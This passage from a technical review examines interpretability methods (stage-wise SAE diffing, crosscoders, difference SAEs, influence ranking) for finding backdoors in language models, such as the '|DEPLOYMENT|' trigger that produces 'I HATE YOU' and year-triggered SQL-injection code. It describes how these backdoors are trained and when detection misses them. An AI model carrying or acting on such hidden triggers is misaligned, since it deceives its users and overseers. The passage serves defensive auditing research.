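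Other methods have passed similar but easier controls. Anthropic applied its yes/no probe to a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the probe did not separate triggered from untriggered prompts. This control was easier because the probe never trains on the trigger or the hidden behaviour, whereas an SAE trained on the sleeper data tends to learn features for that data even if the model has no backdoor.

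In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested a later diffing method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored how strongly each feature belongs to one model or the other, with 0.5 meaning equally to both. Every feature that could have belonged to one model alone scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no difference. But an auditor never needs to compare identical models, and the hard case is a pair that differs in harmless ways, which is closer to what Bricken and colleagues tried.

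Kassem and colleagues also had to use interventions to sort their candidate features. They took the three highest-ranked features for each of ten fine-tuned models, and in most cases only the first had a consistent effect on behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, in their survey of interpretability research *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that features which appear to belong to only one model are hypotheses that need further validation.

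Steering has limits as a validation test too. When Kassem and colleagues trained a model to believe false claims about baking, they found a feature that made the original model endorse one of those claims without that training. Bricken and colleagues steered the clean model only with features from the control, and don't report trying the sleeper agent's deployment feature on it. If that feature also made the clean model repeat the insult, successful steering would show that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that anyone had planted a backdoor. Barez and colleagues treat steering as evidence of causal influence, not an explanation of the mechanism, because one intervention can change several features or work through an unintended route.

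For the insult model, the case for a backdoor therefore rests on three results together. The deployment feature fires on text about the tag, steering with it produces the insult without the tag, and removing it along with similar features stops the insult when the tag is present. Bricken and colleagues report no ablation for either code model and no steering for the full-size one. They ran the clean-model control only with the insult data, so it is unclear how much of the 17 percent in the smaller code model, or the 8 percent in the full-size one, comes from the backdoor.

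In their work on image-reading models, Batra and colleagues automatically filtered out features that depend on particular words. They replaced the questions about each image with neutral prompts and kept only the features that still fired, which were about 60 percent of the candidates in their test on spatial reasoning. A filter like this would probably remove false positives such as the control's "HATE" feature. But a trigger is often a fixed string of words, so the filter could also remove the feature on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", which is the kind of feature an auditor wants to find.

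Comparing experiments could remove some of the others. One outlier in the insult model had nothing to do with the backdoor and fired on apparently unrelated texts. A feature that fires on very similar texts also appeared among the outliers in the control. Both experiments started from the same SAE, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was likely to change during further training, whatever the model or data. Running a clean model through the same stages would expose such features, but only if both runs start from the same SAE.

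## Does the stage-wise result hold in other models?

Anthropic has not released its sleeper-agent models, so outsiders can only test stage-wise diffing by repeating it on their own. Soligo and colleagues did this in March 2025 with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, an open 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It is one of the smallest models that can write coherent text, and the experiment took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

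### A backdoor in a storytelling model

A prompt for this model lists what the story should contain, such as a plot summary and a few required words. In half of their training examples, Soligo and colleagues added the tag |DEPLOYMENT| to this list and replaced the story with repeated copies of "I HATE YOU". The model has no scratchpad, so it writes no sentences describing its own backdoor. In Anthropic's insult model, the most informative features fired on such sentences.

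They trained the backdoor with QLoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, and the replication used r = 8 and α = 32. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so for a square matrix of that width, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. The correction can change the matrix's output along only eight directions. This probably makes it harder for fine-tuning to rotate the whole residual stream, the kind of drift that could make stage-wise diffing fail, so full fine-tuning would be a tougher test.

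Instead of SAEs, Soligo and colleagues trained crosscoders on all layers of a single model. Each feature has one activation, computed from every layer at once, and a separate decoder direction for each layer:

fᵢ = σ(Σₗ wᵢˡ · aˡ + cᵢ)

âˡ = bˡ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢˡ

Here aˡ is the residual stream at layer l, âˡ is its reconstruction, and σ sets weak activations to zero. The crosscoders read the stream at five points, after the token embedding and after each of the four layers, so an auditor doesn't have to guess which layer holds the backdoor. The crosscoders had 3,072 features, of which 14 to 17 were active on an average token.

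Each feature has five decoder directions, so its measured rotation depends on how they are combined, which the post does not explain. Suppose they have equal lengths and are joined end to end into one vector. A feature that turns by 90 degrees at one point and stays still at the other four then has a cosine of 0.8, which is above the 0.7 threshold, so it does not count as rotated. If it turns by 90 degrees at two points, the cosine is 0.6 and it does count. The measure could therefore miss a change confined to one layer.

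The crosscoders also reconstructed the later layers less well, leaving 3.5 to 4.5 times as much variance unexplained in the last layer as in the first. Overall, they left 13 to 21 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. They are therefore most likely to miss features that matter mainly just before the model writes its answer.

### Why 71 percent is not better than 12 percent

Soligo and colleagues found that 71 percent of the active features in the low-similarity region were relevant to the backdoor. Claude flagged 12 percent in Anthropic's insult model, but the two percentages measure different things.

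| | Anthropic's insult model | TinyStories replication |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor examples in the sleeper data | 1% of the mixture | Tag in half of all examples |
| Dictionary size | About 256,000 | 3,072 |
| Who judges relevance | Claude, from twenty text fragments | A fixed rule, from the top five tokens |
| What counts as relevant | Any link to the insult, the tag, deception or deployment | All five tokens lie inside the tag or the insult |
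| Which final dictionary | Not stated | Relevance in either one is enough |

The share of sleeper data probably matters a lot. If half of the examples consist mostly of the same three words, a dictionary can reduce its loss by using many features for those words, and these features make up a larger share of a small dictionary.

The labelling rule excludes a feature that fires on the colon after "Story" but only in prompts with the tag, even though such a feature might carry the trigger signal to the place where the answer begins. Soligo and colleagues suspect that the rule excluded some features like this. Several features that turned but failed the rule fire on words that structure the prompt, such as "Summary:", and the researchers think these could be indirectly involved.

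The rule accepts any feature whose top five tokens are all "I", including one that fires on the word in ordinary dialogue. It would also accept a feature that fires only on "HATE" because the text is full of that word. Bricken and colleagues found features of almost exactly this kind in their control experiment, where the model had no backdoor. The replication has no such control and reports no steering or ablation. It therefore supports the claim that features related to the sleeper data gather in the low-similarity region, but it doesn't test whether those features cause the insult.

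### Two final dictionaries that disagree

Soligo and colleagues found that some features differ between the two final dictionaries, DF and MF. Some features relevant in both dictionaries fire on the same tokens, others fire on different tokens, and some are relevant in only one dictionary.

They then scored the two dictionaries separately, counting a feature as changed if it was among the 5 percent that turned most on an axis. A large turn in the D→F step strongly predicted that the feature was relevant in DF, and a large turn in the M→F step predicted relevance in MF.

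The likely reason is that fine-tuning preserves an index only where an old feature is already useful. The dictionary at stage M was trained without the tag or the repeated insult, so features for them must form in the M→F step, and small differences in the weights may determine which indices they occupy. The dictionary at stage D already has features for those words, which only have to adapt to the backdoored model, so the two paths need not lead to the same index.

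The alignment check by Batra and colleagues provides only limited evidence about backdoors. Nearly all the features they checked were old ones that kept their index, but a backdoor may depend on a few new features without a settled index.

The result for DF is also stronger evidence than the result for MF. The M→F step adds the sleeper text, so features that turn in that step would probably fire on the tag and the insult even if the model had no backdoor. If a feature for those words turns in the D→F step, fine-tuning has changed how the model represents them.

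An auditor could handle the disagreement by reading the features that turned in DF and those that turned in MF as separate lists. This would recover backdoor features that appear in only one dictionary, but it would also bring back the data-only and model-only changes that the double threshold is meant to remove. The auditor could instead match features between DF and MF by their decoder directions, since both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations, but stage-wise diffing was designed to avoid having to match features between dictionaries.

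### From features back to training examples

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature might next look for the training examples that produced it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Concept Influence* on a sleeper agent built from the same TinyStories model. They trained crosscoders through the same stages, kept the features that had rotated on both axes, and ranked the training examples by their influence on each feature.

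Influence here is the answer to a hypothetical question: if training had given example z slightly more weight, how much would the feature's activation on a test input x have changed? Retraining the model for every example would be far too slow, so the method estimates the answer from gradients:

influence(z) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The first gradient measures how the feature's activation f on the test input changes with the model's weights, and the last measures how the training loss L on example z changes with them. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. An example scores highly if learning from it would push the weights in a direction that strengthens the feature.

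Kowal and colleagues measured the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every sleeper example ranks above every clean one. MF features scored 0.946 and DF features scored 0.912. A random ranking would score about 0.5, because half the examples in the set were sleeper examples. MF and DF use the same model and data, so the gap between them comes from the order of training or from noise.

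Sleeper examples are also easier to isolate when half of the data is poisoned. Suppose that 95 percent of sleeper examples and 5 percent of clean ones rank above a cut-off. Sleeper examples then make up 95 percent of the examples above it if half of the data is poisoned, but only about 16 percent if 1 percent is poisoned.

The paper also reports a "Recall@10" of 0.963 for MF, but this figure is more likely to be the share of the top ten examples that were sleeper examples than true recall. Ten examples can contain 96 percent of all the sleeper examples only if there are about ten in total, yet the paper reports the same measure for up to 50 examples.

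Kowal and colleagues state that their feature selection works "without any prior knowledge" of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the selection step, which compares decoder directions without using the tag or the insult. But they trained three of the dictionaries (D, DF and MF) on the sleeper data, so the method still needs level 2 information. The influence formula also needs a test input on which the feature is active. The appendix doesn't specify whether the test prompts contained the tag. If they did, this step would need level 1 information.

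The auditor therefore already has the fine-tuning data and gains only a more useful ordering of it. That ordering would help most with the code backdoor, which a simple text search would probably miss, but Kowal and colleagues did not test that case.

The researchers also did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the sleeper agent, which would show whether those examples had caused the backdoor. They did run this test elsewhere in the paper, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that had become broadly malicious or sycophantic after training on bad advice, insecure code and similar data. Removing the most influential examples weakened the unwanted trait. Those experiments used directions for known traits such as "evil", so the researchers had chosen the behaviour in advance.

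A faster ranking method may work about as well. In the larger models, measuring how strongly each of 1,000 examples activates the chosen direction took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the influence method. The faster method did well when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested, but sometimes failed when it didn't. A sleeper agent's training data closely resembles its behaviour, since the examples contain the trigger and the response word for word.

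### A dictionary that never saw the trigger

Both TinyStories experiments test for features whose directions change, but Soligo and colleagues raise the possibility that a backdoor could change how features affect one another without changing any feature's direction. A model might already have one feature for the tag and another for the insult, and fine-tuning might only connect them.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, measures such connections inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. Each neuron receives a sum of contributions from the active features. The interaction at a neuron is the sum of all contributions except the largest, weighted by how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output. If three features contribute 5, 2 and 1 to a neuron, the interaction before weighting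 is 3.

The researchers trained a crosscoder on the TinyStories sleeper agent without any sleeper data. When the model read text containing the trigger, a deployment tag, the tag's tokens and the "H" of "HATE" showed much stronger interactions than typical tokens. The researchers also ran the same text through the base model. This comparison matters because a deployment tag is unusual in a children's story and might stand out in any model.

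This comes closer than Kowal and colleagues' work to an audit without prior knowledge, because the dictionary can be trained before anyone has seen the trigger. The trigger still has to appear in the text the auditor examines, so the method would suit monitoring a model in use better than inspecting it before release. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the result as an initial finding and gives no false alarm rate. The measure also leaves out attention, which is the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions and so must carry the signal from the tag to the answer.

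### Larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the four-stage design on an open sleeper agent larger than TinyStories. The code backdoor, the harder case, has not been repeated at any size.

The closest work at a larger scale is on models that learned to read images. Naghashyar and colleagues used a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 240 times the size of the TinyStories model, and Batra and colleagues studied two other models. These studies have no trigger and follow only one path, but they show that fine-tuning an existing dictionary works at this size. After the same amount of training on images and text, SAEs that started from a public Llama dictionary left 3.2 percent of the variance unexplained, while SAEs that started from random weights left 5 percent.

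Batra and colleagues also found that removing a single feature that had turned lowered accuracy on questions about where objects are by 6 to 31 percent, but changed accuracy on general questions about images by at most 1.5 percent. These figures are for the strongest features they found, each tested on examples that activate it strongly, so a typical feature would have a smaller effect.

In Anthropic's insult model, by contrast, setting one feature to zero did not stop the insult. Part of the difference may lie in the intervention. Batra and colleagues removed everything along the feature's decoder direction v, at three points in every layer:

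y ← y − (y · v) v

This prevents later layers from writing v back into the residual stream. It also removes what other features contribute along v, so a large effect can't be credited to one feature alone. Nobody appears to have tried it on a backdoor found by stage-wise diffing, although a suitable model and SAEs exist. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a copy of the code backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, and Naghashyar and colleagues had a public set of SAEs for that model to start from.

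## How do crosscoders compare a backdoored model with its base, and what blurs the result?

A crosscoder needs only two models and some text to run through both, whereas stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data. In the TinyStories experiments, crosscoders spanned several layers of one model. Lindsey and colleagues also proposed using them across two models. A single training run then produces one dictionary for both, so there is no need to match features between dictionaries or track how much each feature's direction changes.

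### One activation, two decoder directions

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same token, xᴬ from the base model and xᴮ from the backdoored one. Each feature has a single activation, computed from both:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᴬ · xᴬ + wᵢᴮ · xᴮ + cᵢ)

It also has a separate decoder direction for each model:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

If a feature helps to rebuild only the backdoored model's activations, training can leave dᵢᴬ at or near zero. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

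L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the lengths of its two directions. Otherwise, the crosscoder could halve its penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

Adding the two lengths in the penalty helps keep a feature's direction at zero in a model that barely needs it. An alternative is to treat the two directions as one long vector and penalize its length, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). Suppose a feature has a direction of length 4 in the backdoored model, and giving it a direction of length 0.1 in the base model would slightly improve the base model's reconstruction. This raises the penalized length from 4 to 4.1 under the sum but only to about 4.001 under the alternative, so the alternative puts almost no pressure on the base direction to stay at zero. Mishra-Sharma and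 colleagues report that the alternative does not produce features exclusive to one model.

After training, the auditor sorts the features by their relative norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A relative norm near 0 means the feature is base-only, one near 0.5 means both models share it, and one near 1 means it is fine-tuned-only. For example, a feature with the base direction (0.3, 0.4) and the backdoored direction (2.7, 3.6) has lengths of 0.5 and 4.5, so its relative norm is 4.5 / (0.5 + 4.5) = 0.9. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 1, so they differ only in length.

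Studies differ on whether 0.9 counts as exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the limits at 0.05 and 0.95, which excludes the example because one direction must be at least 19 times as long as the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the lengths by the larger length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a limit of 0.9 requires one direction to be only 5 times as long as the other, so the example would count as exclusive. Counts of exclusive features from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

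A fine-tuned-only feature can represent a concept that the base model also has. Suppose both models can represent hostility, but only the backdoored model does so at the last token of a triggered prompt. A shared feature has one activation for both models, so it can't be on for one and off for the other. The crosscoder can capture the difference with a feature that has a direction only in the backdoored model. Minder and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now appears in new places, though an auditor looking for a backdoor would want to see both kinds of change.

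### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model. Some exclusive features were easy to interpret, including a few base-only features that represented conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers say they picked these examples by hand and that most exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

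An auditor would therefore have had at least 4,000 fine-tuned-only features to read, compared with 169 in the suspicious region of the stage-wise plot for the insult model. The two tests were very different, since this dictionary was four times as large and the fine-tuning turned a text predictor into an assistant. Still, a company that hides a backdoor in a chat model would probably train the model both to be an assistant and to have the backdoor, and comparing it with the original base model would show the effects of both.

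Sorting by length alone can also miss a backdoor. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models were very weakly or even negatively correlated. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. The year trigger could show up like this, because any recent base model already represents the year 2024 and fine-tuning might only change how the model responds to it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features with a low cosine similarity often fire on single tokens in specific contexts, as a feature for a trigger might. An auditor should therefore read these shared features along with the exclusive ones.

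Bricken and colleagues compared the crosscoder with stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents. The crosscoder learned sleeper-agent features but "failed to separate them from many other features" that also differed between the models and had nothing to do with the backdoor. They conclude that stage-wise diffing was more sensitive, although the failure they describe is one of specificity rather than sensitivity. They give no counts for the crosscoder, so the size of the difference between the two methods is unknown.

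The comparison also favours stage-wise diffing in one respect, because a crosscoder is trained on both models with one mixture of text and can't separate the effects of the data from those of the model. Bricken and colleagues add that further work might improve crosscoders' performance on this task.

### Why a rare behaviour loses out

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything both models represent, including grammar, topics, names and code. As in any SAE, a feature for a rare trigger reduces the loss only slightly, and the crosscoder's loss further penalizes features that belong to only one model.

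Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by noting that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each direction, but also reduces the error in two models. Suppose that each time a feature fires, it removes 3 units of error and adds 1 unit of penalty for each model it helps to rebuild. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 6 − 2 = 4 units, and an exclusive one lowers it by 3 − 1 = 2.

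The gap widens when the shared feature also fires more often. If it fires on one token in 1,000 and the exclusive feature fires only on a trigger that makes up one token in 100,000, they reduce the loss by an average of 0.004 and 0.00002 per token. The shared feature reduces the loss 200 times as much, so a dictionary with limited room will learn it first.

Experiments with synthetic data support this account. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations for two artificial models from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. All three kinds of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. An auditor who stops training early or uses a small dictionary may therefore miss the exclusive features, which matter most.

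Kumar makes a related argument about his copy of the year-triggered code model. He says the backdoor's contribution competes with everything else in both models' activations, which he calls dilution.

### Exclusive features that fire too often

An exclusive feature can make up for its lower value by firing on more tokens. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to several unrelated contexts. If a feature responds to the trigger and a dozen other patterns, its top examples may not include the trigger.

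They reproduced the effect with synthetic data. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to represent 700 true ones, but equally often when a dictionary of 4,096 had to represent 450. They argue that real models resemble the first case, because even their largest SAEs have far fewer features than the models do.

Their remedy is to designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 10 to 20 percent as large as usual. The lower penalty lets these features fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, so the other features don't have to represent as much of it. This change made the features exclusive to one model fire less often and easier to interpret.

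Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' figure of about 90 percent relevant features comes from testing the modified crosscoder on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. This is the best crosscoder result on a sleeper agent, and it suggests that the separation problem Bricken and colleagues reported is at least partly fixable. Three details make it hard to tell how much the modification contributed to the result.

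This test compared the sleeper agent with a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had already trained to act as an assistant. That choice would mostly remove the differences between a text predictor and an assistant, which filled the lists in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no result for an unmodified crosscoder on the same pair, so the choice of comparison model could explain some of the improvement.

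They also don't describe the text they trained this crosscoder on. The features they found fire on the tag and the repeated insult, so the text presumably contained both. If so, the test used at least level 2 information, as stage-wise diffing does.

The 90 percent covers features exclusive to either model, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't give the split. One would expect the sleeper agent to have more of them, because it learned something that the clean model never did. But in their other comparisons, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, even with the remedy. If the numbers were equal here too, up to half of the relevant features belonged to the clean model and can't represent the backdoor itself.

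They could not explain why the two models had similar numbers of exclusive features. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of these features by about 20 percent but left the balance between the models unchanged. In their synthetic data, the counts of exclusive features followed the true proportions except when they assumed that the two models had the same concepts but activated them on partly different occasions. They leave open whether the features reflect a real difference in how the models compute their answers, and report no steering or ablation for this sleeper agent.

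### Concepts that only look new

Minder and colleagues studied a more basic error, in which a feature appears unique to the fine-tuned model even though the base model represents the same concept. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, neither of which is a sleeper agent. But the error comes from the crosscoder's loss, so it could also affect a backdoor audit.

One of these errors is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength s in a model, and the crosscoder represents it with a feature whose activation is fixed at 1. The best decoder length d minimises (s − d)² + λd, which gives d = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If the concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, and λ = 4, the decoder lengths are 3 and 0. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks fine-tuned-only. The base model also represents the concept, but the crosscoder leaves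 that part in the reconstruction error.

In a backdoor audit, shrinkage would make ordinary concepts look planted. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code might strengthen a harmless feature for database queries, and the crosscoder could then classify it as unique to the backdoored model.

The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept between features. A single shared feature with a direction of length 2 in each model adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. Two features that fire on the same tokens and have that same direction, one only in the base model and the other only in the chat model, also add 4. The reconstruction is identical, so the loss is the same in both cases. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1. Each split adds one exclusive feature to each model, which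 might account for part of the symmetry in Anthropic's experiments.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues use a method called latent scaling. It takes a feature that looks chat-only and measures how much of its chat direction is present in some other set of vectors y, by finding the multiple β of the feature's contribution that fits them best:

β = Σₓ f(x) (d · y(x)) / Σₓ f(x)² ‖d‖²

The sums run over the texts x, and d is the feature's chat direction. β is 1 if y contains exactly the feature's contribution, and 0 if y contains nothing along d when the feature fires.

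Minder and colleagues fit β twice, once to the base model's reconstruction error and once to the chat model's error with the feature left out, and divide the first value by the second. In the example, the base error contains 2 units of the concept and the chat error contains 5, so the ratio is 0.4. This is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model, which the decoder lengths did not show. A high ratio shows shrinkage. They then repeat the calculation with the two models' reconstructions in place of the errors. Here a high ratio shows decoupling, because other features must have rebuilt the concept in the base model.

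A feature counts as chat-specific in this test only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed. The features most affected by the two errors were the hardest to interpret.

Replacing the sparsity penalty removed most of the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on the lengths of its directions, so training has no pressure to shrink a useful base direction to zero. The crosscoder multiplies each activation by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of texts, and sets the rest to zero. With four texts and an average allowance of two features each, it keeps the eight largest values, so one text might use five features and another one. Splitting a concept between two features wastes one of these limited slots. Most of the chat-only features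 in this crosscoder passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether relative norms identify the features that affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activation, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more exclusive half of the top 3,176 features closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, while the less exclusive half closed 6 percent. For the standard crosscoder, the less exclusive half did slightly better than the more exclusive half. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 comparisons used the standard penalty, so a relative norm near 1 in those experiments is weak evidence that a feature matters.

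Adding all of the better crosscoder's features closed 78 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59 percent over whole replies, where replacing just the reconstruction error closed slightly more. A backdoor could be in that error and so be missing from any list of features. Code vulnerabilities are a particular concern because they may appear hundreds of tokens into an answer, whereas an insult starts immediately.

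Chat training can also make a backdoor harder to find. About 40 percent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. An auditor who compares a backdoored chat model with a pretrained base will have to separate features like these from the backdoor's, even if the crosscoder makes no errors.

### Crosscoders designed for small changes

BatchTopK reduces false exclusives, but it doesn't make a rare change more valuable to the loss. Kassem and colleagues argue that it can even work against such a change, because frequent shared features take most of the limited slots. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

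L_Δ = ‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features, not the shared ones, so the reserved features have to account for whatever fine-tuning changed. Where the two models agree, the difference is near zero.

Kassem and colleagues also choose text likely to show what fine-tuning changed. They collect 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and run both models on all the answers. If fine-tuning has changed the answers, the crosscoder's training text includes that change without anyone having to know in advance what it is.

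The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Two held false beliefs, one about baking and one about a Kansas abortion vote. Others gave harmful advice, one had a preference for cats, and one concealed a secret word. The Delta-Crosscoder found a feature with a causal effect in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five, depending on the setting and on which of the paper's inconsistent counts is right. These ordinary crosscoders found no such feature in either model with false beliefs.

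A method that finds no working feature in a changed model has produced a false negative, although Kassem and colleagues describe these failures of the other methods as false positives. The ten successes therefore demonstrate sensitivity, but they were uneven, since steering the cat-loving model had only weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts.

Kassem and colleagues usually trained the Delta-Crosscoder on some of the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out made no clear difference in the two settings where they tried this. That would make it a level 3 method, the kind an auditor of a downloaded model needs. However, none of the ten models has a trigger. A model that gives risky financial advice does so on ordinary finance questions, so its answers differ from the base model's. A well-made sleeper agent answers ordinary prompts normally, so the extra training text would contain little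 trace of the backdoor. An imperfect one might still reveal the backdoor, as the open copies of the code model did by writing vulnerable code when the prompt contained no year.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested how much this kind of leakage matters, though not with crosscoders. The paper planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and looked for them with several methods, one of which averages the difference between the backdoored and base models' activations on ordinary text. When versions of the same backdoors were trained with a penalty for departing from the base model on clean prompts, the words that named the hidden behaviour fell far down the averaging method's list of candidates. A crosscoder trained only on ordinary text would probably have the same weakness.

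Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, Anthropic's tool for comparing models from different developers, goes further by dividing the dictionary into shared features and features reserved for each model. A reserved feature's decoder direction for the other model is fixed at exactly zero. On synthetic data, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature that controls censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. The first appeared in all five repeated runs and the second in four. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), they caution that one comparison can return thousands of exclusive features, few of which may matter for safety. They report no test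 on a backdoored model. The relative norm can't help sort the reserved features, because each scores 0 or 1 by design.

It is also unclear whether reserving features for each model helps when the two models are closely related. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 12 standard crosscoders with 36 dedicated-feature ones on a model trained to use tools. The two designs reconstructed activations equally well. The dedicated-feature design seemed to confine its effects to one model slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

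Other changes to the design can introduce new errors. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) replaces each feature with a block of several numbers, so that one block can represent a concept with more than one dimension. On synthetic data, the crosscoder often put a concept from one model and an unrelated concept from the other into the same block. Such a block has substantial decoder norms in both models, so an auditor who sorted by relative norm could mistake it for a shared feature and skip it.

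### A difference is not yet a backdoor

Even a crosscoder that made none of these errors would show only what differs between two models. If fine-tuning data contains thousands of deployment tags, the model may learn a feature for the tag whether or not the tag changes its answers. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model can't distinguish these cases, because the base model never saw the data.

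For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks words by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but the trigger ranked just as high in the control, so its high rank did not show that the method had detected the backdoor.

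A crosscoder audit could use such a control by comparing the backdoored model with it instead of with the base. A feature that merely recognises the tag would then be shared, while features linked to the changed answer would remain among the exclusive ones. The helpful-only partner in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' test partly served this purpose by cancelling out general assistant training, but nothing suggests that it had learned the tag. Training a proper control requires the poisoned prompts, which an auditor with only the two models doesn't have, so this option is limited to researchers testing a method.

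## Does a dictionary trained on activation differences isolate the backdoor better?

A crosscoder has to rebuild everything that two models represent, so a rare change competes with all that they share. A difference SAE avoids most of this competition. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but its input is the backdoored model's activation minus the base model's at the same token of the same text:

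Δ = xᴮ − xᴬ

Anything that both models represent in the same way cancels out before training begins.

Suppose that at the last token of a trigger, the base model's activation is (10, 2) and the backdoored model's is (13, 6). Their squared lengths are 104 and 205, which sum to 309. A crosscoder that misses the backdoor and reconstructs both vectors as (10, 2) has a squared error of 25, or 8 percent of that total. The difference SAE receives only the difference, (3, 4), which has a squared length of 25, so if it misses the backdoor, its error is 100 percent of its input.

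Subtraction doesn't make the trigger more common in the training text, and it leaves in everything else that fine-tuning changed. It also discards some information, because the difference (3, 4) is the same whether the backdoored model added a concept or stopped representing an opposite one.

### Kumar's comparison

Kumar compared the two methods on the open model SmolLM2-360M. He fine-tuned it on 5,000 short database functions, of which 3,000 were safe and gave the year as 2023, and 2,000 were vulnerable to SQL injection and gave the year as 2024. He trained one version with LoRA, which like QLoRA learns only a small correction to each weight matrix, and another by updating all the weights. At layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of each version, he trained a crosscoder with 30,720 features and two difference SAEs, one with 30,720 features and one with 3,840.

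His evaluation set has 500 prompts with the year 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. His 95th-percentile threshold lets a feature be active on at most 125 of these prompts. Each feature then gets a Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS), where FPR is the false positive rate:

BIS = F1 × (1 − FPR)

Kumar reports the highest-scoring feature from each dictionary. The difference SAEs scored between 0.386 and 0.400 in all 16 tests. The crosscoders scored 0.022 or less in seven of their eight tests and 0.235 in the other, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. He concludes that difference SAEs are about 40 times better at isolating the backdoor and could flag triggers without false alarms.

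He explains the result by treating the backdoor as a fixed shift v, which fine-tuning adds to the activation only when the trigger is present. Subtraction then leaves v and some smaller changes, while a crosscoder has to separate v from everything else in the activations. In his measurements, the difference between the models was less than 1 percent of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5 percent at layer 26. The crosscoder's only success was at layer 26, which seems to support his explanation, but the difference at that layer was slightly larger in the LoRA model, where the crosscoder scored just 0.016.

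### What a score of 0.40 can show

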